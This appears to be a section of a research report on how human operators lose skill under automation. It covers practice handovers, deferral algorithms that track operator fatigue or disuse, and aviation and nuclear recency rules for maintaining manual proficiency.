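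None of the 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills in the long term. Two tested manual performance soon after people had used the automation. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed support, and the other found a slight decline with adaptive support. The experiments therefore support deliberate deferral as a way to restore attention within minutes or hours, but they don't show that it preserves skill over months. The best reason to expect it to is Tatel's finding that accuracy fades more slowly when people can practise occasionally.

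### Bursts of frequent targets

If people miss rare events partly because they have learned to expect nothing, a spell of frequent events might reset that expectation. In 2007 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this in a simulated baggage search. In a typical version of the task, described in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, members of the public looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with 20 threats among either 40 bags or 1,000.

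*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) reports seven changes that Wolfe's team tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that helped people catch more rare targets was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they had been right. False alarms also rose, which suggests that people had become more willing to report a target but no better at recognising one. In signal detection terms, *c* fell while *d′* stayed about the same.

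Peltier and Becker also report that later experiments, including one of their own, failed to reproduce Fleck and Mitroff's finding that a correction key removes most of the effect.

Becker and colleagues repeated the burst experiment with 102 students, who searched 250 displays for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. The researchers added 50 practice displays with feedback, either in one burst or scattered through the session. Both arrangements improved detection on the ordinary displays about equally. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent, so these students do seem to have become better at finding the target. In a later version with eye tracking, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent. The students looked first at items that resembled the target they had practised most, but looked at no more items than before.

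A drawback of that focus appeared in another version, where students searched for both a T and an O. Some of them saw the same letter in every practice display, and they got better at finding only that letter. Practice also took up a large share of the displays, one in four.

The effect can last beyond a single session. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) analysed answers from people using an online app to judge whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. After a block of 80 pictures with feedback, half of which showed cancer, people were more willing to report cancer in the next block. The change was as large in the second half of that block as in the first, and it didn't depend significantly on the delay between blocks, which ranged from minutes to days. People's ability to tell cancers from moles hardly changed.

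Feedback on a block with few cancers had the opposite effect, making people more reluctant to report one. An operator who gets prompt confirmation on flight after flight that nothing was wrong may be learning the same reluctance.

Researchers disagree about how much feedback matters. In Wolfe's data, blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next block. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis, explains that people who receive feedback only during the bursts use them to estimate how common targets are overall. But Becker and colleagues concluded that practice displays help because they make targets seem more common, and that feedback alone doesn't account for the benefit. The difference may come from the tasks, because people know when they have found a T but can look at a dozen melanomas without realising how many there were. Failures of a landing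 model may be as hard to recognise as melanomas, in which case pilots would need an explanation after each practice case.

### Fictional threats in real luggage

Many airports already mix practice into live work. A threat image projection system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and screeners who spot it learn at once that it was fictional. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that the system makes screeners see threats more often, gives them feedback they would otherwise lack, and produces a score for each screener. At many airports, European Union rules bar screeners who score too low from going back to work until they have retrained and passed a test.

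Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88 percent of the fictional threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate how realistic 600 of the threat images were. About 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. In some images the threat passed through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle among neatly packed things. In others it was somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as on top of a small purse. Among images of loose items in trays, 65 percent were unrealistic, compared with 8 percent for bags.

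Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes may start looking for flaws in the image instead of threats, and their scores will then overstate how well they find real threats. Peltier and Becker cite a report of miss rates as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different kind of test and can't be compared directly with the 88 percent, but it is a reason not to take 88 percent as the detection rate for real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, because two-thirds of the images looked realistic.

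There is less evidence that inserted cases help people find real ones at work. In *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, Wolfe mentions some evidence that bursts of practice are useful at airports, but had not had the chance to try them in radiology. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image.

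### What carries over to the flight deck

Pilots probably form expectations about failures much as screeners do, so practice should make them readier for a real failure. The practice also has to resemble the failures that matter. Becker's students got no better at finding a letter they hadn't practised, and a pilot who often takes over a healthy aircraft may likewise get no better at recognising a faulty altimeter. The 1996 experiment is more encouraging because its participants noticed more silent failures after the manual spell, but they had spent that spell on the same task in which the failures occurred.

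Fake cases are riskier in flight than in baggage screening, because a pilot who reacts to a false altitude reading moves a real aircraft, while a screener who reacts to a fictional gun only delays a passenger for a few seconds. False readings therefore belong in a simulator. In flight, the airline can hand the pilot a real approach that the model could have flown, with every instrument reading correctly.

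A practice image also takes only seconds, so a screener can see many in a shift, but a pilot makes only one landing per flight, which makes bursts like Wolfe's impractical in service. Smaller exercises can provide some of the missing practice. For example, the pilot could estimate the aircraft's position before the display shows the model's estimate, which exercises judgement without changing who is flying.

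### Choosing the cases and the timing

Handing a practice case to the operator lowers the chance of a correct decision by the difference between the model's chance of getting it right and the operator's. Near the threshold of the standard deferral rule, these chances are almost equal, so handing over a borderline case reduces accuracy very little on average. Borderline cases also resemble real handovers more closely than easy ones do, so they seem ideal for practice.

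However, if the rule relies on an outdated estimate of the operator's accuracy, handovers do more harm than expected, especially with the operators who are most out of practice. Errors on hard cases may also have worse consequences. It seems safer to start a pilot on easy approaches and move to harder ones as results allow. If an airline never moves beyond easy ones, its pilots will land well in clear weather but get little practice at navigation and fault diagnosis, the skills that Casner's pilots had most trouble with. Their records would still look good, just as screeners score well on crude fakes.

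The length of a handover determines which skills it exercises. A pilot who takes over shortly before touchdown mostly practices hand-eye control. An earlier handover also makes the pilot work out where the aircraft is and what has to happen next.

Operators who know when practice is due can prepare for it and relax the rest of the time, much as the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study let their minds wander between callouts. Random timing prevents this but leaves some long gaps. Suppose a pilot flies 40 times a month and each flight has an independent 1 in 40 chance of a practice handover. The pilot gets one a month on average, but has about a 5 percent chance of getting none in a given three months. The airline can set a maximum gap, but pilots who know the rule will know when a handover is due.

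Operators of highly automated systems respond so rarely that there may be too little performance to measure, as Parasuraman and colleagues warned in their Navy report. That would make it hard to limit handovers to pilots whose performance slips, as the 1996 result might suggest doing. Johnson found that systems which switched control in response to performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and she cites experiments in which they sometimes made people feel more anxious and tired. Giving every pilot some practice avoids relying on this measurement, and the airline can add more for those who do badly in separate tests.

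The system shouldn't hand over a case for practice when the crew is already busy, another system has failed, the weather is poor or there is little time to recover from a mistake. In Casner and Schooler's study, pilots made fewer than half of the callouts that came due while they were occupied with something else, so an unneeded handover at such a moment could cause the kind of lapse it was supposed to prevent. Pilots also need to be able to refuse practice or quickly return control to the automation. The airline should record refusals, because the pilots who refuse most often will get the least practice.

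Keeping the model running in the background makes practice safer, since it can warn the pilot or take back control. But a pilot who relies on it to do so may learn less.

### Whether to say that it is practice

Airport screeners know that some of the threats they see are fake, but not which ones. The same arrangement is riskier in a cockpit because practice handovers could far outnumber real ones. With 20 practice handovers a month and one real handover every two months, only one handover in 41 is real. If they all use the same signal, a pilot who assumes that each one is practice will almost always be right, and may treat a real one as another false alarm and react slowly.

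Separate signals solve this problem. One would mean that it is the pilot's turn to fly, and the other that the model can't continue. Announced practice doesn't prepare the pilot for surprise, but a simulator can do that more safely than a real flight.

Unexplained handovers can also damage trust in the model. In one study that Johnson reviewed, users came to distrust an automated system that changed modes too often or for no clear reason, and wondered whether it was malfunctioning. She recommends showing people which mode the system is in and, preferably, why. Peltier and Becker describe a laboratory experiment in which falsely telling people that they had missed targets raised both detection and false alarms. If an airline deceived its pilots this way for long, they would almost certainly find out.

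### When practice pays for itself

A simple calculation, with invented figures, shows how much practice is worth its risk. Suppose the system hands over *N* = 20 practice cases a month and each adds *e* = 0.002 routine errors, because the operator is slightly less accurate than the model. Practice then costs 0.04 routine errors a month. Suppose there are also *H* = 0.5 real handovers a month, and practice cuts the operator's chance of failing at one from *p₀* = 20 percent to *p₁* = 10 percent. It then prevents 0.05 serious failures a month. If a serious failure costs as much as *C* routine errors, practice pays when

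$$C > \frac{N e}{H\,(p_0 - p_1)} = \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 0.8$$

A serious failure costs more than a routine error almost by definition, so practice pays easily in this example. The answer is less comfortable when the figures change:

| Assumption | Routine errors added per month | Serious failures prevented per month | Practice pays if a serious failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.8 routine errors |
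| Practice cuts failure only to 18% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 4 |
| One real handover every 20 months | 0.04 | 0.005 | 8 |
| Each practice case adds 0.02 errors | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 |
| Both of the last two | 0.4 | 0.005 | 80 |

Rarer handovers weaken the case for practice because there are fewer failures to prevent. They also leave an unpractised operator less prepared to take over, which partly restores the case. If an operator who takes over once every 20 months would fail 40 percent of the time without practice and 10 percent with it, practice breaks even when a failed takeover does as much harm as 2.7 routine errors, instead of 8.

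Twenty cases a month may also be more than the operator needs. In the monthly skill formula from the previous section, with *a* and *m* both at 0.1, skill settles at 0.33 with only the real handovers, 0.71 with two practice cases a month, 0.85 with five and 0.95 with twenty. If the chance of failure falls linearly as skill rises, the first five cases provide about 83 percent of the benefit of all twenty. The other fifteen are worth adding only if a serious failure does more harm than about 3.5 routine errors. Practice cases also reduce coverage. If each case is a whole flight and the pilot flies 40 times a month, 20 practice flights lower coverage from about 99 percent to 49 percent.

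All of this assumes that practice causes only routine errors. On a landing, a practice case could itself end in a serious failure. If the added chance of that is *r* per case, the net number of serious failures prevented each month is

$$H\,(p_0 - p_1) - N r$$

In the original example, this reaches zero when *r* is 0.0025, or one in 400. Above that level, practice causes more serious failures than it prevents, however much harm each failure does. With one real handover every 20 months and the original failure rates, the limit is one in 4,000. An airline that wants to practise in service therefore has to show that its practice landings are safer than this limit, and the limit gets stricter as the model hands over less often.

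## Deferral rules that respond to the operator's changing ability

The risk of a practice landing depends on how well the pilot is flying at the time, but the standard deferral rule treats the operator's accuracy as fixed. Two methods published in 2026 let it vary. Mou and colleagues train a system to learn when an operator tends to be accurate and to take account of the operator's latest result. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, which counts the cases the operator has already handled. Both teams were mainly thinking of operators who get tired, and an operator who is out of practice needs almost the opposite treatment.

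### A rule that changes with time

People's accuracy can change a lot in a few hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 83 percent in the early morning to 72 percent in the late morning. To allow for such changes, they add a time index *t* to the operator's side of the standard rule. The system defers when

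$$P_t(M_t = Y \mid x) \;\geq\; \max_k P(Y = k \mid x)$$

Here *t* is the position of a case in a sequence, such as 30 for the thirtieth image in a session. The model's side has no *t* because Mou and colleagues assume the task stays the same. The new rule can improve on the old one only if the operator is better than the model at some times and worse at others.

The system has to estimate the left side. A simple version learns a separate deferral score for each position in the sequence. A more elaborate version uses a recurrent neural network, which processes cases in order and carries a memory from one to the next. For each case, the network computes a deferral score from the image's features, its memory and whether the operator's last known result was right or wrong. The system defers if this score is at least as high as the score of the model's best answer. The network receives the operator's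 result at every step during training, but in use it receives one only after a deferral and reuses it until the next one arrives.

Training the deferral rule requires an operator's answer to every case. No suitable dataset includes these answers, so Mou and colleagues simulated the operators and their drift. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, the simulated operator's accuracy followed the curve of one of three real annotators. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, accuracy rose and fell over a working week in a pattern based on a study of radiology residents. On a set of tweets used for hate speech detection, accuracy followed invented curves.

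| Task and simulated operator | Standard rule | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs, first annotator | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, second annotator | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs, third annotator | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| X-rays, general residents | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| X-rays, emergency residents | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| Tweets, steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets, warm-up then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
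| Tweets, improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The percentages are the combined accuracy of the model and operator. The X-ray figures are the chance that the system ranks a scan with a finding above a scan without one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The simple version did about as well as the network on photographs and X-rays and slightly worse on tweets.

Gains in an ordinary workplace would probably be smaller than these. Only 18 of the 2,571 photograph annotators lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and Mou and colleagues chose their three from among those 18. The largest gain came with one of the three who had also failed the dataset's attention checks. For the X-rays, the researchers found that realistic drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they amplified it until the operator's accuracy ranged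 from about 50 to 100 percent, in what they describe as a stress test.

The best evidence from real behaviour is a test that replayed 200 answers by each photograph annotator. The network beat the standard rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

Most of the benefit came from knowing how far into a session the operator was. When the researchers withheld the operator's results from the network, accuracy on photographs fell by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned when in a session each operator weakened. The results helped more when an operator performed unexpectedly, adding 0.58 points during a sudden 15-point dip in the first annotator's accuracy. An airline would struggle to learn a similar timetable for skill decay, because it would need records of many pilots going months without practice.

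A learned timetable can also perform poorly when the task runs past its end. Mou and colleagues trained on sequences of 50 photographs and then extended them to 60. When they lowered the third annotator's accuracy by ten points in the extra steps, the network did 1.6 points worse than the standard rule. The simple version, which reused its last deferral score, stayed slightly ahead.

### A rule that plans for fatigue

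Mou and colleagues' simulated operators follow the same curve whatever the system does. In FALCON, each deferral changes how accurate the operator will be on the next one. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat deferral as a constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices in which each choice affects the situation at the next, with limits on some running total. It has five parts:

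- The state is the current case and the workload *ρ*, the number of cases the human has handled in this session.
- The action is to give the case to the AI or to the human.
- The workload rises by one if the human takes the case and stays the same if the AI does.
- The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- The constraint is a lower and an upper limit on the number of cases the human handles.

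The human's accuracy *w* depends on the workload. It rises during a short warm-up and then falls as fatigue sets in:

$$w(\rho) = \begin{cases} w_0 + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_0)\left(\dfrac{\rho}{\rho_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \leq \rho_1 \\[2ex] w_{\text{base}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - \rho_2)}} & \text{if } \rho > \rho_1 \end{cases}$$

Accuracy starts at *w₀*, peaks after *ρ₁* cases and then declines towards *w*<sub>base</sub>. The decline is half complete after *ρ₂* cases, and *k* sets how steep it is. With one set of Zhang and colleagues' illustrative values and a session of 200 cases, accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent over the human's first 10 cases, then falls to 85 percent after 75 cases and 72 percent after 100.

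FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, each with a different fatigue curve. If the human's share of the work leaves the permitted range, a penalty grows until the share returns to that range. To get coverage of about 40 percent, the researchers set the human's share between 55 and 65 percent. Since every deferral tires the human a little, the system can do better by saving deferrals for cases where the AI is weak.

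Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on everyday photographs, tissue slides, microscope images of bone and pictures that people had labelled by emotion. Averaged over all levels of coverage, its accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 points higher than that of the best competing method. They also tried it on three fatigue patterns without retraining it for any of them:

| Simulated human, photographs | FALCON | Best competing method |
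|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Tires normally | 76.2% | 71.6% |
| Tires rapidly | 71.7% | 67.5% |

Sharing the work between the human and the AI gave better results than leaving it all to either one when the human tired, but not when the human stayed accurate.

Planning ahead seems to account for much of FALCON's advantage. Zhang and colleagues gave a standard deferral method the same kind of memory as FALCON but did not train it to plan. The added memory improved the method's performance at high coverage and reduced it at low coverage, and the method still performed worse than FALCON at every coverage level.

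These humans were simulated too. One test used a fatigue curve from real radiologists, whose detection rate fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 mammograms. The researchers applied that curve to simulated answers on tissue slides, and FALCON again did best, but this shows only that FALCON can handle a realistic rate of decline.

### Tired operators and unpractised ones

Neither method models disuse. In Mou and colleagues' experiments, the operator's accuracy depends only on the time step, so even an operator modeled as improving with practice would improve without receiving a single case. In FALCON, cases that the AI handles have no effect on the human, so someone who sits idle for 100 cases is as accurate afterwards as before. Every session starts with a fresh human, however long it has been since the last one. Work improves the human's performance only during the warm-up.

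The remedy for fatigue makes disuse worse. Sending fewer cases to a tired radiologist allows some rest, but handing control less often to a pilot who has hardly flown by hand for months removes what practice was left. A system that relies only on recent errors can't distinguish these operators, since both are making more mistakes.

An operator's recent workload can help show whether errors come from fatigue or disuse. Errors that appear after a long run of cases and disappear overnight suggest fatigue, while errors that appear after weeks with few cases suggest disuse. A rule that covers both must track at least how much work each operator has done so far in the shift and how much they have recently practiced each skill. Mou and colleagues' framework could accommodate this, since they note that a description of the operator's current state could replace the time index. FALCON would need a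 second quantity in its state that rises with practice and falls with time.

### The seventh month

An invented example shows what happens when a rule tracks disuse without trying to prevent it. Suppose the model is right on 60 percent of hard cases. The operator starts at 90 percent and loses 5 percentage points every idle month, and hard cases are too rare to provide any practice. One rule keeps using the original 90 percent, while another always uses the operator's true accuracy.

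| Idle months | Operator's accuracy on hard cases | Result with the fixed figure | Result with tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | Operator decides, 90% right | Operator decides, 90% right |
| 3 | 75% | Operator decides, 75% right | Operator decides, 75% right |
| 6 | 60% | Operator decides, 60% right | Operator decides, 60% right |
| 7 | 55% | Operator decides, 55% right | Model decides, 60% right |
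| 12 | 30% | Operator decides, 30% right | Model decides, 60% right |

At six months the operator and the model are equally accurate on hard cases, and the standard rule gives ties to the operator. In the seventh month the tracking rule stops deferring hard cases. This is the better decision on each case, by 30 percentage points at the end of the year. But the system's accuracy on hard cases has still fallen from 90 to 60 percent, and the rule does nothing to restore it. If the model then fails completely, the operator who takes over will get only 30 percent of hard cases right.

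With a better model, the rule would stop deferring hard cases sooner. If engineers raised the model's accuracy on these cases to 75 percent, deferral would stop in the fourth month. This assumes that the operator's accuracy declines in a straight line, which is a simplification. An operator whose accuracy levelled off above the model's would keep receiving hard cases.

### When the estimate goes stale

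The example also assumes that the system always has the operator's true accuracy. In practice, it can measure that accuracy only on the cases it defers. Suppose the airline retrains the operator in the ninth month and restores the original 90 percent. The system has stopped deferring hard cases by then, so it gets no data showing the improvement and continues to handle those cases itself. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system that rarely defers can't detect an expert's recovery.

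An overestimate of the operator's ability is therefore easier to correct than an underestimate. The system keeps deferring to an operator it overestimates, and the operator's errors eventually lower the estimate. Once it underestimates the operator, it stops deferring, so the estimate stays too low.

While deferrals remain rare, they also give poor estimates of the operator's ability. Measuring an accuracy of about 90 percent to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes roughly 140 cases. An operator who receives one hard case a month would need more than eleven years to handle that many, and their ability would have changed long before then. Someone also has to establish whether each decision was correct, which may take time. In Mou and colleagues' tests, delayed results did more damage than missing or incorrect ones. For the first annotator, delivering results only every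 ten steps removed more than half the benefit of having them, while revealing only a quarter of them removed less than a third.

Mou and colleagues suggest occasional extra deferrals to gather evidence, as in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026). At each step, that paper's algorithm has a small probability of picking at random among all the possible answers and experts instead of making its usual choice. With ten possible answers and one operator, only one random pick in eleven would consult the operator, and the rest would be guesses. A landing system would have to limit its experiments to handovers that are safe for the operator to take.

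Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain technical assumptions, the algorithm's average shortfall per case relative to the best fixed rule approaches zero. Their proof allows experts' reliability to vary over time, but assumes this variation is fixed in advance and unaffected by what the algorithm does. The proof therefore doesn't cover an operator who gets worse because the system stopped deferring.

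Random handovers are also a slow way to measure an operator's ability when the relevant cases are rare. If a hard case comes up every five months and the system hands over one in ten such cases at random, the operator is tested on one about once every four years. Tests outside live work would be much quicker.

### Giving weight to future skill

A rule can keep the operator in practice only if its objective counts what practice is worth later. Let *s* be the operator's current skill, *s⁺* the skill after taking this case and *s⁻* the skill after leaving it to the model. Let *V* be the number of correct decisions the team can expect in future, given the operator's skill. The system then defers when

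$$\max_k P(Y = k \mid x) - P(M = Y \mid x, s) \;\leq\; V(s^+) - V(s^-)$$

The left side is the accuracy lost by handing over this case, and the right side is the future value of the practice. If the right side is zero, this is the standard rule. FALCON makes the same kind of trade-off, but its right side is negative once the human has warmed up, because extra work tires them. When skill fades with disuse, the right side is positive, so the system should sometimes defer even when the model is more likely to be right.

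Whether a deferral rule assigns practice cases can depend on the period over which its objective counts errors. In the example, suppose four easy practice cases a month would keep the operator's accuracy on hard cases at 90 percent, and giving each one to the operator lowers the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point. Practice then adds 0.04 errors a month. With one hard case every five months, it prevents 0.01 errors in the first month, rising to 0.06 from the sixth month on. Over six months, practice adds 0.24 errors and prevents 0.21, so a system that minimizes errors over that period would reject it. Over a year, it adds 0.48 and prevents 0.57. If an error on a hard case does twice as much harm as one on an easy case, practice prevents more harm than it adds within four months.

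Huang and Vishnoi represent the long-run value of skill more simply, with a penalty on delegation, but a fixed penalty works less well inside a deferral rule. Adding 10 points in the operator's favour would only delay the point at which the operator stops receiving hard cases from the seventh month to the ninth. On easy cases, where the operator trails by one point, the same 10 points would send every case to the operator and leave none for the automation. The value assigned to practice has to fall once the operator has had enough of it.

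Requiring a minimum number of cases to go to the human avoids this problem, and FALCON already does this by setting a lower limit on the human's workload. Zhang and colleagues use the limit to reach a chosen coverage, but an airline could adapt it to guarantee each pilot some practice every month. A system that otherwise maximises accuracy would tend to fill that quota with the cases where handing over reduces accuracy least, even if the pilot learns very little from them.

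### Routing tasks for training

Operators learn more from some cases than from others. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) builds this difference into a decision process with three kinds of task. Training tasks are likely to improve a worker's skill, while repeated tasks are easy and improve it less. The AI cannot solve novel tasks, but a highly skilled worker may be able to. For a pilot, a training task might be an approach without the moving map, a repeated task might be a hand-flown landing in clear weather, and a novel task might be an unfamiliar instrument failure.

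In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose choosing tasks according to what a person needs to learn. They suggest occasionally deferring to people on purpose to maintain their skills. They also suggest keeping experts mentally involved by asking them to explain their judgements in detail or to list in advance what might go wrong.

For junior staff, Tomašev and colleagues also describe "curriculum-aware task routing systems", which would track each person's progress and assign tasks just beyond what that person can do alone. The AI would help at first, for instance by providing a template or doing part of the work, then withdraw as the person improved. They prefer this to having juniors watch an AI work. They worry that organisations will first automate the narrow, repetitive tasks on which people build expertise.

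Tomašev and colleagues did not test this proposal. It also needs changes for experienced operators, who mainly have to recover old skills rather than acquire new ones. Tsim and colleagues consider recovery the simpler problem in principle, since the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. A router for airline pilots could prioritize the skills that have gone unused longest and matter most at a handover. A pilot who had landed by hand several times that month but had not navigated without the computer for a year would then take over during the arrival instead of just before touchdown.

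Timing also affects how much accuracy is lost by giving the operator practice. At the start of the seventh-month example, handing the operator a hard case loses no accuracy, because the operator is more accurate than the model. By the twelfth month, it lowers accuracy by 30 points. A router that waits for clear signs of decline will therefore assign practice when it reduces accuracy most.

Any such router needs a detailed record of each person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use such records to monitor individual workers, and they recommend using the records only for deferral decisions. Pilots, especially the least confident, have a reason to refuse practice if they expect a poor practice landing to count against them.

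## Practice outside live handovers: manual flying, simulators and recency rules

A system that picks practice cases for a pilot can only choose from the flights an airline operates, and hardly any of those include a faulty altimeter. Airlines therefore also need a practice schedule that sets how much unaided work pilots do and how often. Crews can do some of this practice on ordinary flights by switching the automation off, but they have to do the rest in a simulator. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set minimum amounts of recent practice for decades, and their rules are a useful starting point for scheduling practice for a deferring model's operators.

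### Three landings in 90 days

Under the recency rule in 14 CFR 121.439, a US airline pilot may not serve on a crew without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*, version current in July 2026). The pilot may make the landings in a full flight simulator, but then every crew seat needs a qualified person in it. The instructor also can't use the repositioning feature, which would put the aircraft straight back on the approach after each landing.

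A pilot who misses the deadline has to make three more takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. One takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine. One landing must follow an instrument approach to the lowest minimum the airline is authorised to use, and one must end in a full stop. The check pilot may ask for more manoeuvres before certifying that the pilot is proficient.

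Staying current is therefore easier than becoming current again. Three landings in clear weather are enough, and the rule does not require the pilot to fly them by hand, without the flight director or without the computer for navigation. An airline that introduces a landing model would have to agree with its regulator on whether a landing flown by the model counts.

The legal minimum of three landings in 90 days is one a month. At that rate, a pilot's skill settles at 0.50 in the earlier monthly formula, with *a* and *m* both at 0.1. The formula is only illustrative, but Haslbeck's study of long-haul captains gives direct evidence that meeting the minimum doesn't guarantee precision. The captains landed about three times as often as the minimum requires, and a quarter of them still strayed beyond the licensing limit when they flew by hand.

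Some pilots need the simulator even to meet the recency minimum. Relief pilots on long flights take over during the cruise and seldom land. Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?* describes simulator landings as a routine chore for these pilots, and adds that many domestic pilots also needed them during the pandemic.

### Shifts, drills and tests for reactor operators

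US rules require more of nuclear plant operators. Under 10 CFR 55.53, in eCFR's *Licenses*, a reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter to stay active, which is 56 or 60 hours, or a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under a licensed colleague before resuming, including a complete tour of the plant and all shift-change procedures.

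Shifts keep operators familiar with the plant, but a quiet shift gives them no practice at emergencies. A companion rule, 10 CFR 55.59, deals with those. Operators follow a requalification programme that lasts up to two years and then starts again. They have to pass a written examination and, every year, an operating test. The standard programme lists 27 control tasks and plant events for each operator to practise, wherever they apply to the plant's design:

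- Twelve come up every year. They include starting up and shutting down the reactor, controlling feedwater by hand, and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power.
- Fifteen come up every two years. They include a failed nuclear instrument, a control rod in the wrong position, and a malfunction in an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction.

The events most like a silent failure of automation are on the two-year list. That seems a long interval for anything that depends on diagnosis, since Mengelkoch's pilots had lost a significant amount of cognitive skill after four months, though operators may meet similar problems in other exercises. Senior operators also get credit for directing a colleague at the controls, which exercises their judgement but not their control skills. A plant can replace the list with its own programme if the programme follows a systematic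 approach to training and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves it.

These requirements could change. In February 2026, the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) listed the operator licensing rules for revision and gave April as the estimated date for a proposal. As of early August, the NRC had not amended the two rules since December 2024.

The nuclear rules require a minimum amount of ordinary work, rehearsal of a separate list of rare events, and a test of whether the operator can still do the job. A minimum number of landings covers only the first requirement. An airline can adopt all three, even if the nuclear industry's numbers don't suit flying.

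### Advice to fly by hand

*Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), a safety alert from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists six manual exercises for rare events that the agency had recently added to required airline training: slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed readings, a hand-flown instrument departure and arrival, recovery from extreme attitudes, stall prevention and recovery, and recovery from a bounced landing.

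The airspeed exercise covers one of the three faults that Casner and colleagues introduced, the one that led almost every pilot into a stall warning. The six exercises don't cover the other two, the lagging altimeter and the skewed heading indicator. They also don't cover navigating by radio beacon, so a pilot could complete all six and still get lost without the computer, as most of Casner's pilots did.

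The FAA relies on encouragement to get pilots to fly by hand on ordinary flights. Its *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) reported an increase in manual handling errors and warned that continuous use of automation could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft from trouble. It advised airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand when workload is low, and to make sure pilots know when the automation should stay on, such as when workload is high or a procedure needs the autopilot's precision. Most of a jet's cruise needs that precision, because aircraft above 29,000 feet may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically.

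By 2017 the FAA was encouraging pilots to occasionally hand-fly entire departures and arrivals, and possibly entire flights. The captain decides case by case, weighing the weather, terrain, traffic, time of day, the crew's experience and physical state, and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA also recommends practising with different combinations of equipment, including with the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director all off.

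That last combination is probably the most valuable, because the flight director does much of the pilot's instrument scanning. In Gillen's study, 80 percent of the pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet, yet their average grades on raw data were below the licence standard, so hand flying with the flight director on was apparently not enough to keep them at that standard.

The longest guidance is the FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), an advisory circular that airlines don't have to follow. Its definition of manual flying includes flying without the moving map or the flight management computer, so pilots also practice navigation. The FAA also wants airlines to have a specific policy for giving relief pilots regular time at the controls, and a plan for restoring pilots' manual skills after short and long absences.

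European guidance is similar and equally voluntary. In 2013, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that some airlines required full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encouraged pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2013) recommends manual flying in recurrent simulator training and, when feasible, in service. It also describes how airlines can check whether their policy is working. They can use recorded flight data to track how often, how far and in what pattern pilots deviate from the airline's usual precision, and then allow more or less manual flying.

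The American and European documents do not specify an amount of practice. The FAA advises against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless an airline has validated scientific evidence for the figure. This caution is reasonable, because a pilot who is short of hours at the end of the month might fly by hand on an unsuitable day, and an hour of straight flight in calm air teaches less than a ten-minute approach. But the 90-day landing rule and the minimum number of reactor shifts are also quotas.

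If each captain decides how much to fly by hand, the pilots least sure of their flying may practise least. An airline could avoid this by recording each pilot's unaided practice and booking a simulator session for anyone who falls below a threshold, which would also mean that nobody has to fly by hand in poor conditions to meet a quota.

### The 2016 audit

Three years after its first alert, the FAA did not know whether pilots were flying by hand more often. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often airline pilots fly manually. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation was in use 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis had confirmed this.

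The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of these told pilots to use the highest level of automation and to fly by hand only in "low-threat" environments. This policy resembles the FAA's own advice, but it left pilots almost no opportunity to fly by hand because, according to the airline's senior managers, they rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

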